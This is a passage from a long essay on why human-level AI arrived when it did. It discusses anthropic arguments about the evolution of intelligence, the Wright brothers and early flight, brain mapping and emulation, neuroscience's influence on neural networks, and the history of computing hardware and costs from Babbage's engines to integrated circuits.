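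An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, which has little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and know of no good way to narrow the range. Later forecasters have used estimates of evolution's total compute as a ceiling on what human-level AI needs. Developers of today's language models instead adjust a network's weights directly, so these estimates are little evidence of how much compute they needed.

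Both versions of the argument rely on (2), and Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is to that step. They describe two possible worlds. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both worlds, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The likelihood ratio between the two worlds appears to be 1, in which case the bare fact that humans evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

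Shulman contrasts this with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People would be here to ask about sonar even if no animal had it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about whether the ratio is 1. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment in which God flips a coin. On heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. A person who knows this wakes up in one of the rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

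Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the person reasons as if picked at random from all the observers who exist in some chosen group. Before seeing the room number, the person considers heads and tails equally likely. If the number is 10 or lower, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone sees such a number if the coin lands heads, but only 1% do if it lands tails.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails is therefore a hundred times as likely as heads before the person sees the number. Seeing a low number exactly cancels this advantage, making heads and tails equally likely.

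The rules give very different results when applied to evolution. If the chosen group is all evolved civilisations, SSA gives a ratio of 1, so people have to look for other evidence. Under SIA, the world where intelligence evolves easily is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, because it contains that many times more planets with observers like us. No realistic biological discovery could outweigh such a factor, and it is uncomfortable to reach so strong a conclusion about biology without studying any organisms. SIA also has the odder consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to the existence of infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it.

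Even for a person who prefers SSA, other animals provide evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since developed good memories and tool use in lineages separate from the human one. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in the observers' own lineage, so these other cases are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without great luck.

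This evidence has two gaps. All of these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, which may have been lucky. And no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by becoming the dominant tool-users. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports (2) and that SSA offers mixed, perhaps moderate, support.

### The dispute over hard steps

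The timing of evolution is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, a large fraction of the Sun's life of about 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable, and that humans are a rare exception. On this view, the path to humans included one or more hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the time Earth stays habitable.

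The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. People hear only about burglars who succeed. In those cases, a lock that would take a million years on average opens in about the same time as one that would take ten hours, because both had to open within the hour. The timing therefore does not show how hard a step was, but it does limit how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so among the planets that complete them within a habitable period T, a fraction (t/T)ⁿ have done so by time t. If Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish that early.

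Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. The usual candidates, such as the origin of complex cells, look improbable because each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first to succeed may have occupied the available space and kept rivals from developing.

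Mills and colleagues explain humanity's late arrival by the state of the planet. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of its history. If they are right, the later steps toward humans were impossible for most of the past four billion years, and it is a mistake to count that time as repeated failure. It is the same mistake to count all the time since brains first evolved as a failure to produce AI. Mills and colleagues say that they have not refuted the hard-steps model, only offered a testable alternative.

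Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but keeps hard steps in the model. In the simple model, the last of n steps comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, so an arrival at 80% suggests four steps. Watson adds periods when the next step could not happen because the environment was still changing. With 1.5 billion years of such delays in a habitable period of 5.7 billion, the best fit falls to between two and three hard steps. His candidates for these steps are the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, probably the origin of complex cells, and the set of traits that separates humans from their closest animal relatives.

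Observations of distant planets could help decide between the two accounts. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers should almost never find a planet with an atmosphere like Earth's, whereas most long-lived planets with life should end up with one if there are no hard steps. Watson warns that oxygen can build up without life, so astronomers would need to look for gases such as methane alongside it.

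The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how long Earth will remain habitable. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future implies fewer steps. In the simple model, lengthening the habitable period from about 5.7 to 6.8 billion years would reduce the estimate from four steps to two. But there is no limit to how improbable a single step can be, so a low count does not imply that intelligence is common.

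For AI, where the hard steps fall matters more than how many there were. Engineers have electricity and computers, so they do not have to repeat the origin of photosynthesis or of complex cells, however lucky those events were. A hard step between apes and humans would be more worrying, and the two papers from 2025 disagree about whether there was one. Watson thinks there was, because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Six months earlier, Mills and colleagues had questioned whether this step was hard, because other animals show tool use, problem-solving and social learning to some degree, and because humans may have driven their nearest rivals to extinction. Even if Watson is right, a step that was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, who can train a network on what people have already written.

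## Why a working example did not supply a design

Engineers do not have to repeat evolution's hard steps, but they cannot copy a brain just because they have one to look at. Someone who keeps geese has a working example of flight, but to build an aeroplane they would also have to learn what holds a goose up, and then find materials and a source of power that could keep a machine in the air. Centuries can pass between having a specimen, understanding how it works and building something that does the same job.

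### Birds and the first aeroplanes

A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward. In 1799 the Englishman George Cayley sketched a flying machine that separated the two jobs, with fixed wings for lift and some other device for the push. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, credits him with turning inventors away from imitating birds and says his ideas dominated every nineteenth-century attempt.

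A fixed-wing aircraft needs an engine that is powerful for its weight. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, guessed that people had learned to fly soon after their engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight. He then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that it was close to bird muscle. Figures that a research assistant collected for other engines showed that the ratio had risen over the years and that the Wrights flew at about the time it reached the level of a bird. Kokotajlo concluded that engines determined the decade in which people first flew, and insight and experiment who did it.

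Kokotajlo admits that his assistant could not find the power or weight of many engines, that many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power for its weight, and that the bird figure comes from a single species. He doubts that this matters much, since histories would probably have mentioned an outstanding engine, and doubling or halving the bird figure would barely change the graph. The larger weakness is that flight is only one case, and he himself calls it weak evidence.

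Figures from the time support his point about the engines. In his introduction to Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), the engineer Octave Chanute recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 builders had reduced steam engines to 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines to between 12½ and 15. When the Wrights planned their powered machine, they asked manufacturers for an 8-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower. None of the 1886 engines on Chanute's list came near that ratio, which builders could easily beat by 1901.

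The lack of a suitable engine explains why nobody flew in 1886, but it explains less well why people had to wait until 1903. Wilbur Wright said in a 1901 talk that an 8,000-pound machine built by the inventor Hiram Maxim had lifted itself off the ground nearly eight years earlier. It came to nothing because nobody could balance or steer it. Engines that could lift a machine and its crew were therefore available for most of a decade before anyone made a controlled, powered flight.

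Wright thought that wings and engines were already good enough and that balance was the one serious problem left. Watching birds had not revealed this problem, because a bird balances so well that an observer notices only the flapping. As he put it, "We only learn to appreciate it when we try to imitate it." Practice was also very hard to get. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made some two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896, but Wright estimated that they amounted to only about five hours in the air over five years.

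*The Early History of the Airplane*, by Wright and Wright, describes how the brothers solved the problem. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, which becomes unworkable as a machine gets larger. The Wrights instead twisted the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle, gained lift and rose. According to Culick, Wilbur got this idea from watching birds. In free flight, twisting the wings sometimes had the opposite effect, because the steeper wing also met more resistance, slowed down and dropped. They fixed this with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting.

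They also found that the published tables of air pressure were wrong. Their 1901 glider lifted far less than the tables predicted, so they built their own instruments and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. NASA describes the results as the most detailed data in the world for designing wings. Shipbuilders had used propellers for a century but had no theory the brothers could use, so the brothers spent months working one out. Their propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or the American astronomer Samuel Langley had achieved. With propellers like Maxim's or Langley's, the Wrights would have needed about 16 horsepower to get the same thrust, and their engine produced 12.

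Langley had a much better engine than the Wrights. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* reports that it produced 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds without its accessories, or about 2.3 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' engine weighed about 17 pounds per horsepower, if it met their planned weight of 200 pounds. But Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

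Both failures seem to have involved problems with the aircraft's structure or launch. Langley had enlarged a small model that flew well, and Smithsonian Magazine says that the wings snapped on the second attempt. Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* says that the aircraft caught on its launcher both times. Control would probably have been the next difficulty, because the pilot had no flying experience and, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*, could have done little more than sit as a passenger.

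Kokotajlo claims only that more engine power makes a workable design easier to find, so Langley's failures don't refute him. He says himself that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. More power helps with wings and propellers, since a strong engine makes up for poor ones, but it helps less with balance. As an example of a crude design that very powerful engines would allow, Kokotajlo describes a U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. But a low centre of gravity does not steady such a craft, and the Wrights reported that it made earlier flying machines swing like a pendulum.

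Culick agrees with Kokotajlo that someone else would have invented the aeroplane if the Wrights had not. Nobody can check this, but people in several countries were working on it, and engines kept improving. The evidence fits a slightly looser version of Kokotajlo's claim, in which engines narrowed the date of the first flight to a period of perhaps twenty years, and work on control determined when in that period it happened.

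### Echoes, fertiliser and the Sun

Kokotajlo would like a proper survey of inventions that have an obvious counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight is typical. Three well-known cases suggest there is no standard order of events.

| Natural example | When people understood it | When an artificial version worked | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats find their way by echoes | About 1940 | 1918, when Paul Langevin detected a submarine by its echo | Electrical equipment to make and pick up sound too high for human ears |
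| Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia | 1880s for the bacteria's role; 1990s for the structure of the enzyme they use | 1909 in Fritz Haber's laboratory, 1913 in a factory | A good catalyst, and steel vessels that could hold hot gas at some 200 atmospheres |
| The Sun fuses hydrogen | Late 1930s | 1952 in a bomb; no power station by 2026 | A fission bomb to supply the heat; for a power station, a way to hold the hot gas together long enough |

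Engineers had working sonar before anyone knew that bats used it too. Lazzaro Spallanzani reported in 1794 that blinded bats could still find their way in the dark, and Louis Jurine's experiments showed that they needed their ears to do it. But nobody could hear the bats make a sound. *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* recounts that Hartridge eventually proposed very high-pitched calls, but nobody could test the idea until G. W. Pierce invented an ultrasound detector about two decades later. *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* suggests that the study of animal sonar could have begun about 135 years earlier if Spallanzani had compared notes with the explorer Alexander von Humboldt, who heard oilbirds clicking as they flew around a dark cave in Venezuela.

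Haber did not copy bacteria either. The bacterial enzyme makes ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure, while Haber used heat, high pressure and a metal catalyst, decades before biochemists could describe the enzyme. This fits the pattern Kokotajlo expects. Fusion is harder to reconcile with his view, because physicists have understood the Sun's reactions for more than eighty years and still have no fusion power station. The Sun's enormous mass produces the gravity that holds its gas together, and engineers cannot reproduce that.

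### When people could begin to read the brain

A person who opened a skull in antiquity saw soft, folded tissue with no visible working parts. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Even under a microscope, brain cells were too crowded and transparent to tell apart until 1873, when the Italian physician Camillo Golgi found a silver stain that turns a few cells completely black and leaves their neighbours clear.

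Santiago Ramón y Cajal improved the stain and from 1888 argued for what is now called the neuron doctrine, that the brain consists of separate cells that pass signals to one another. Golgi studied similar slides but believed that the fibres formed one continuous net, and he still said so when the two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1906. Until Cajal's view prevailed, no one had a good reason to think of the brain as a network of individual units.

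Recording the signals from single nerve fibres required electronics. Edgar Adrian did it in the 1920s with valve amplifiers, which had come from radio. He found that a fibre sends either a full impulse or nothing, and that a stronger stimulus produces more frequent impulses, not larger ones. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how an impulse arises, based on measurements inside the giant nerve fibre of a squid.

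A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. The first complete one describes a worm with 302 neurons. The biologist Gerry Rubin, who joined the worm project's laboratory in Cambridge in 1971, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons automatically. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they printed photographs and followed each neuron by hand with coloured markers. They published the map in 1986.

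Researchers have since mapped the fruit fly's nervous system. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the map of the male fly's nervous system that appeared in September 2026 covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years spent on checking. The tracing depended almost entirely on AI. Neural networks came before the map and helped people make it, so their development can't have depended on it.

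### Copying a brain whole

The most literal way to use the brain as a design is emulation, which Chalmers expected to take centuries at most. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says that emulation requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a body. Recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008 in the number of neurons and the speed of measurement combined. But nobody has recorded every impulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm.

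Even a perfect wiring map leaves out much that a simulation needs. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that it gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross them, or how each cell behaves electrically. Philip Shiu and colleagues made the simplest possible guesses in 2024. They treated every neuron in the fly's brain as identical, a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and they set the strength of every connection by one rule:

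strength from neuron j to neuron i = k × (number of contacts from j to i)

The strength is positive if neuron j excites its targets and negative if it quiets them, and k is a single number that the researchers tuned by trial and error for the whole brain. When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neurons the fly uses for feeding, a striking result for so crude a model. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly does, while learning matters more in a mammal's cortex, so the same shortcut may fail in larger brains.

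In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems went further, saying that it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the published code built on Shiu's model, and that the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. In September, two days after the male fly map appeared, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra showed a virtual fly moving around the game Minecraft. 新智元 took this as a sign that whole-brain simulation was coming within reach of individuals, although the student had not yet released his code. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations did not run all the way from the senses through the brain to movement, and some relied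 mainly on a separately trained program.

Larger brains are much further off. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons. The images alone would cost $200 million to $300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, so better tracing software could greatly reduce the total. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a few decades as the likely wait for a human emulation. Past plans are a reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and several of its goals proved harder than expected, according to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report.

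### What AI borrowed from the brain

Programmers reached today's AI without an emulation, but they did take ideas from neuroscience. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a greatly simplified neuron. Because a real one either fires or does not, they gave theirs only two outputs:

output = 1 if the number of active inputs is at least θ, and 0 otherwise

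With two inputs and a threshold θ of 2, the unit fires only when both inputs are active, which is the logical operation "and". With θ = 1, it fires when either is active, which is "or". McCulloch and Pitts also allowed inputs that stop a unit from firing, which gives "not", and these three operations are enough to build any logical circuit. Their units could not learn. The unit that distinguished a 0 from a 1 descends from theirs, with adjustable weights and a smooth formula in place of the sudden threshold.

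AI also drew heavily on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who from the late 1950s recorded from single cells in the part of a cat's brain that handles vision. Some cells fired only when the cat saw a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others responded to a particular angle anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each cell of the second kind receives signals from many of the first kind.

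The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer of units detects small patterns such as edges, and units in the next layer fire if one of those patterns appears anywhere nearby. Further pairs of layers do the same with larger patterns. Since an edge looks the same wherever it falls, all the units that detect it can share one set of weights. On the 28-by-28 scan of a digit, a 5-by-5 detector fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. Separate detectors would need 14,400 weights in total. Sharing reduces that to 25, so the network has far less to learn. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained networks of this type with backpropagation in 1989, and a network of the same type won the image contest in 2012.

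These borrowings help explain why AI did not come earlier. Hubel and Wiesel needed amplifiers and fine electrodes to make their findings, so nobody could have based a program on those findings before the instruments existed. But Fukushima had taken what he needed from biology by 1980, 32 years before the breakthrough, so a lack of knowledge about the brain does not explain that delay.

Engineers also left most features of the brain out of their networks. Typical networks have no impulses, chemical messengers or growth of new cells, and backpropagation probably differs from the way a brain learns. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not come from a map of any animal's brain. State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* calls modern AI fundamentally different from brains despite the similar terms.

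### Does a complicated brain mean that AI is hard?

People often argue that AI must be far away because the brain has some important feature that nobody knows how to build. Kokotajlo thinks such arguments are almost worthless as they stand. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for human-level AI, human brains would still look exactly as they do.

He gives several reasons to expect a complicated brain whether or not a crude design would work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution had to find ways to use energy and space efficiently. A childhood ten times longer is not practical for animals, so evolution built in instincts that reduce how much they have to learn. Much of the brain's complexity may not even serve intelligence, since an animal also has to want food and offspring. Finding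 that the brain is complicated therefore hardly changes the odds that a crude design would work. The argument applies only where engineers can be wasteful, which they usually can, because a computer does not have to run on the 20 watts that a brain uses.

For the argument to hold, a critic has to show that AI needs the missing feature and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough compute. Aeroplanes fly even though they use far more energy than birds and cannot land on a branch.

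The best candidate for such a feature is the ability to learn from little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers train the largest language models on more than ten trillion words and word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as many. Kokotajlo sketches the critic's case himself, drawing on the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Running a company or designing a new chip offers few chances to practise. A slow learner would make expensive mistakes, and the world would have changed by the time it became good at the job. Larger networks need fewer examples, but perhaps still more than people do, and a blind search for a better method could take as much computation as replaying a good part of evolution.

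Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its factual claims, and he thought some of them were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's efficiency or control. Efficiency turned out to be unnecessary, and although control was necessary, the Wrights went from their first kite to a practical aeroplane in six years.

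Control also supports the critic's case, though. People achieved it by recognising the problem and finding a way to practise, which Langley's 52-horsepower engine could not do for them. If learning from little data is like control, more compute alone will not be enough, and the solution could come quickly or slowly depending on who looks for it and how.

Later systems have weakened the critic's case but not settled it. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched typical human scores on a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play on each, roughly as much practice as the human testers had. Large language models need an enormous amount of text for training, but can then often pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's message. But games and short written tasks give quick, clear feedback, while a new manager has to learn over months from a handful of decisions whose results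 are hard to interpret. Success at Atari is not much evidence that a machine can do that.

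## Hardware: why there was no machine to run it on

Training a neural network takes a huge amount of arithmetic, and for most of history nobody had a practical way to do it. The network that won the 2012 image contest needs about 1.45 billion FLOP to process one picture. Calculating the changes to its weights roughly triples that, and training went through 1.2 million pictures about ninety times, for a total of about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion words and pieces of words. At six FLOP per weight for each word or piece, the same rate as in the small digit network, its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

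Suppose that people two thousand years ago had somehow known the method and had the pictures. The world then had roughly 250 million people. If every one of them had done one operation every ten seconds, day and night, they would have managed 25 million FLOP/s between them:

4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP / 2.5 × 10⁷ FLOP/s = 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 600 years

GPT-3 would have taken them about 400 million years. The table repeats the calculation for the Analytical Engine, ENIAC, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that trained the 2012 network. The Analytical Engine was a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but never completed. A GPU is a chip for drawing video game graphics.

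| Who or what does the arithmetic | Operations per second | The 2012 network | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million people | 25 million | 600 years | 400 million years |
| Analytical Engine | one every 3 seconds | 45 billion years | 30 quadrillion years |
| ENIAC | about 670 | 22 million years | 15 trillion years |
| One GPU of 2012 | about 500 billion | 11 days | 20,000 years |

ENIAC could do 5,000 additions or about 357 multiplications a second, and the table assumes equal numbers of each. The GPU's speed is the one achieved in practice when the network was trained on two GPUs for five to six days.

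Ten seconds per operation overstates how fast people in the ancient world could calculate. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) takes as its standard a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. Training uses about as many multiplications as additions, so the average is 43.5 seconds per operation, and the estimate rises from 600 years to 2,600. At that speed, one person would need about 430 years to train even the single unit that tells a 0 from a 1, compared with ten years at one operation a second.

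Communication would have been a bigger problem. Training the 2012 network meant adjusting its weights after every 128 pictures, about 840,000 times in all, and each round had to finish before the next could begin. In each round, 250 million people would have had about six hours of arithmetic each, and then someone would have had to combine their results and send out the new weights. If messengers had needed only a month to do that, all the rounds would have taken about 70,000 years.

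People also make mistakes. Swade, in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, cites an 1834 writer who found 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes of mathematical tables, including some in the lists of corrections. Errors like these led Babbage to think of calculating by machine.

### Babbage's engines

Babbage began with a difference engine, which produces a table of numbers using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the last. To get the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7 to make 9, then adds 9 to 16 to make 25. Babbage represented each digit by the position of a toothed wheel.

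The British government paid for the first full-sized machine, Difference Engine No. 1. Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, made about 12,000 of its 25,000 parts before the two men fell out in 1833 over the cost of moving the workshop. By Clement's last bill, the project had cost £17,470, as much as 22 steam locomotives. The government gave up on it in 1842, partly because the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, called the machine "worthless". Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage designed a simpler version, Difference Engine No. 2, but the government rejected it too.

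Historians often wrote that Babbage failed because Victorian workshops could not make parts precisely enough. Swade, a curator at the Science Museum in London, led a project to build Difference Engine No. 2. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the Science Museum wanted to know whether Babbage could have built the engine and whether it would have worked.

Swade's colleagues measured surviving parts of the first engine and found that Clement had made matching pieces to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. They judged that the standard they set for the new parts was within the reach of nineteenth-century craftsmen. They also had to correct some mistakes in the drawings. The mechanism that carries a 1 to the next column could not have worked as Babbage drew it, so they reversed some parts, and they added missing locks using only devices that he could have had. In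 November 1991 the engine completed its first full calculation, a table of seventh powers. Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2* records that the museum added the printer in 2002. (Nordhaus writes that the rebuilt engine failed to do its job, but Swade, who was there, reports that it had worked without error since that first calculation.)

The project is good evidence that precision did not stop Babbage, but weaker evidence that he could have finished, because the museum made repeated parts with computer-controlled machine tools and welded pieces that Babbage would have had to forge. Even then, the engineers had to adjust parts by a few thousandths of an inch before the carrying mechanism ran properly. Babbage's workmen could have reached the same accuracy, but would have needed far more time and therefore far more money. Swade puts the cost of the modern engine at just under £300,000.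 When the exhibition opened, Tech Monitor reported that the whole project cost £750,000 and that the museum blamed Babbage's failure on politics, society and finance.

Organisation mattered too. Babbage had no fixed-price contract with Clement and no way to replace him quickly. The museum insisted on such a contract, and when its contractor went bankrupt in June 1990, the museum hired the firm's two engineers the next day and continued the work.

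Few people wanted such a machine. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard finished a cruder difference engine with a wooden frame in 1843, and later built two more. Bromley (1982), in *Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, 1838*, says the Scheutz design soon fell into disuse because it lacked Babbage's locks and was unreliable. Nordhaus estimates that fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators of any kind existed at the start of the 1870s. Sales grew as businesses needed more bookkeeping, and manufacturers made about 780,000 calculators in the 1910s alone. If Babbage had worked seventy years later, he would have found many more customers and many more workshops used to making small, identical parts.

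The Analytical Engine, which Babbage began designing after the break with Clement, was much more ambitious. It would have followed a program on punched cards, taken different steps depending on earlier results, and carried out any calculation its user could break into arithmetic. Bromley thinks Victorian engineers could have built it, though with great difficulty and expense. He checks the most demanding part, a column of 80 short metal pieces that must lift together to carry a digit. If each piece were 3 thousandths of an inch too long, the column would be about a quarter of an inch too tall. Bromley thinks even that would probably have worked, and Clement's parts were more accurate. Babbage was still trying to find cheaper ways to make the parts when he died in 1871. His son, Henry Babbage (1910), recalls in *Babbage's Analytical Engine* that his father had begun to make the calculating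 section in metal only a few years earlier.

A finished Analytical Engine would have been about the size of a small locomotive and would have taken about 3 seconds to add two 40-digit numbers. That is much faster than a person with a pen, but a neural network needs only a few digits, and a person can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds. The small program that tells a 0 from a 1 would have taken the engine thirty years even if multiplication were as fast as addition, and it was much slower. Memory would also have been a difficulty. In *On the Mathematical Powers of the Calculating Engine*, an 1837 manuscript, Babbage considers a store of a hundred numbers and proposes putting any others on cards. The program's single unit has 784 weights. Better funding could have given Victorian Britain a programmable computer, but it would have been far too slow for even the smallest learning program.

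### From the electromagnet to the chip

A faster computer needed switches without heavy moving parts, and these came from more than a century of work on electricity. In 1800 Alessandro Volta made the first battery, which gave experimenters a steady current. Twenty years later Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that such a current moves a compass needle. People then learned to make magnets they could turn on and off, and used them to build relays. In a relay, the current in one circuit opens or closes a switch in another. Telegraph and telephone companies bought relays in large numbers.

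A relay has to move a piece of metal, which takes several thousandths of a second. A vacuum tube is faster because it moves only electrons. They leave a hot wire inside an airless glass bulb and fly to a metal plate, and a small voltage on a grid in between can stop them or let them through. Lee de Forest was able to add the grid in 1906 because lamp makers had already learned to seal a glowing wire in a glass bulb and pump out the air. Electric lighting relied on generators, which use electromagnetism. Radio and telephone companies improved the tube because they needed amplifiers. By the time engineers wanted fast switches for calculating, they could buy tubes by the thousand.

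They also needed to know how to connect the switches. In the mid-nineteenth century George Boole had worked out an algebra for statements that are either true or false, but it had little practical use until there were large switching circuits to apply it to. In 1937 Claude Shannon, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that the same algebra describes relays. Two switches one after the other let current through only if both are closed, which is "and". Two switches side by side let it through if either is closed, which is "or". An engineer can therefore write down a calculation in Boole's symbols and turn it directly into wiring. To add two binary digits A and B, for example, a circuit needs two outputs:

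carry = A and B

sum = (A or B) and not (A and B)

If both digits are 1, the carry is 1 and the sum is 0, giving 10, which is two in binary. Shannon's idea depended on relays, not tubes, and ENIAC's designers did without it by counting in tens. Nearly all later designers chose binary. Bromley explains that an electronic circuit with two states is much easier to make than one with ten, whereas Babbage's wheels could have ten positions as easily as two.

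ENIAC had about 18,000 tubes, and its operators set up each new problem by moving cables and switches, which could take days. Reading the instructions from cards would have made setup quicker, but the machine would have spent most of its time waiting for the next card. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a design called EDVAC, which kept its instructions in the same electronic memory as its numbers. This stored program would have had little use without electronic switches, because cards can supply instructions fast enough for a slow machine.

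The stored program also removed a limit that Babbage's engine had shared with ENIAC. Bromley points out that neither machine could work out during a calculation which stored number to use next. Changing 784 weights would have required 784 separate memory references. A stored program can use one instruction for all the weights by altering the instruction's reference after each change. Training a network consists almost entirely of loops of this kind.

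Tubes used a lot of power and burned out, so a machine with thousands of them often had a broken one. In December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Laboratories made a switch out of a piece of germanium, the first transistor. They relied on the quantum theory of solids, which physicists had developed since the late 1920s, and on very pure germanium, which manufacturers had learned to make for wartime radar. Bell wanted a better amplifier for telephones and would probably have looked for one even without computers. Computer makers, who needed switches by the thousand, adopted the transistor between 1953 and 1956, by Nordhaus's dates.

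Workers still had to wire the transistors together one by one. In 1958 and 1959 Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce found ways to make several transistors and their connections in a single piece of material, called an integrated circuit or chip. This was possible only because a transistor, unlike a vacuum tube, is a pattern of impurities in a solid. From then on, engineers could make computers cheaper and faster by shrinking the pattern. Intel's first microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) gives 37 million for a chip from 2000 and 2.3 billion for one from 2009. A GPU consists of many copies of the same small calculating unit, so it is worth making only when a chip has room for them all.

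### The price of a calculation

Nordhaus collected the speeds and prices of more than two hundred calculating devices, from pen and paper to the personal computers of 2006. The table shows the typical cost, in 2006 dollars, of doing as much calculation as one person can do by hand in a million seconds (about 278 hours).

| Period | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| By hand | $458 |
| Late nineteenth century | $146 |
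| 1900 to 1939 | $92 |
| 1940s | $26 |
| 1960s | 3 cents |
| 1980s | 0.005 cents |
| 2000 to 2006 | about one seventy-millionth of a cent |

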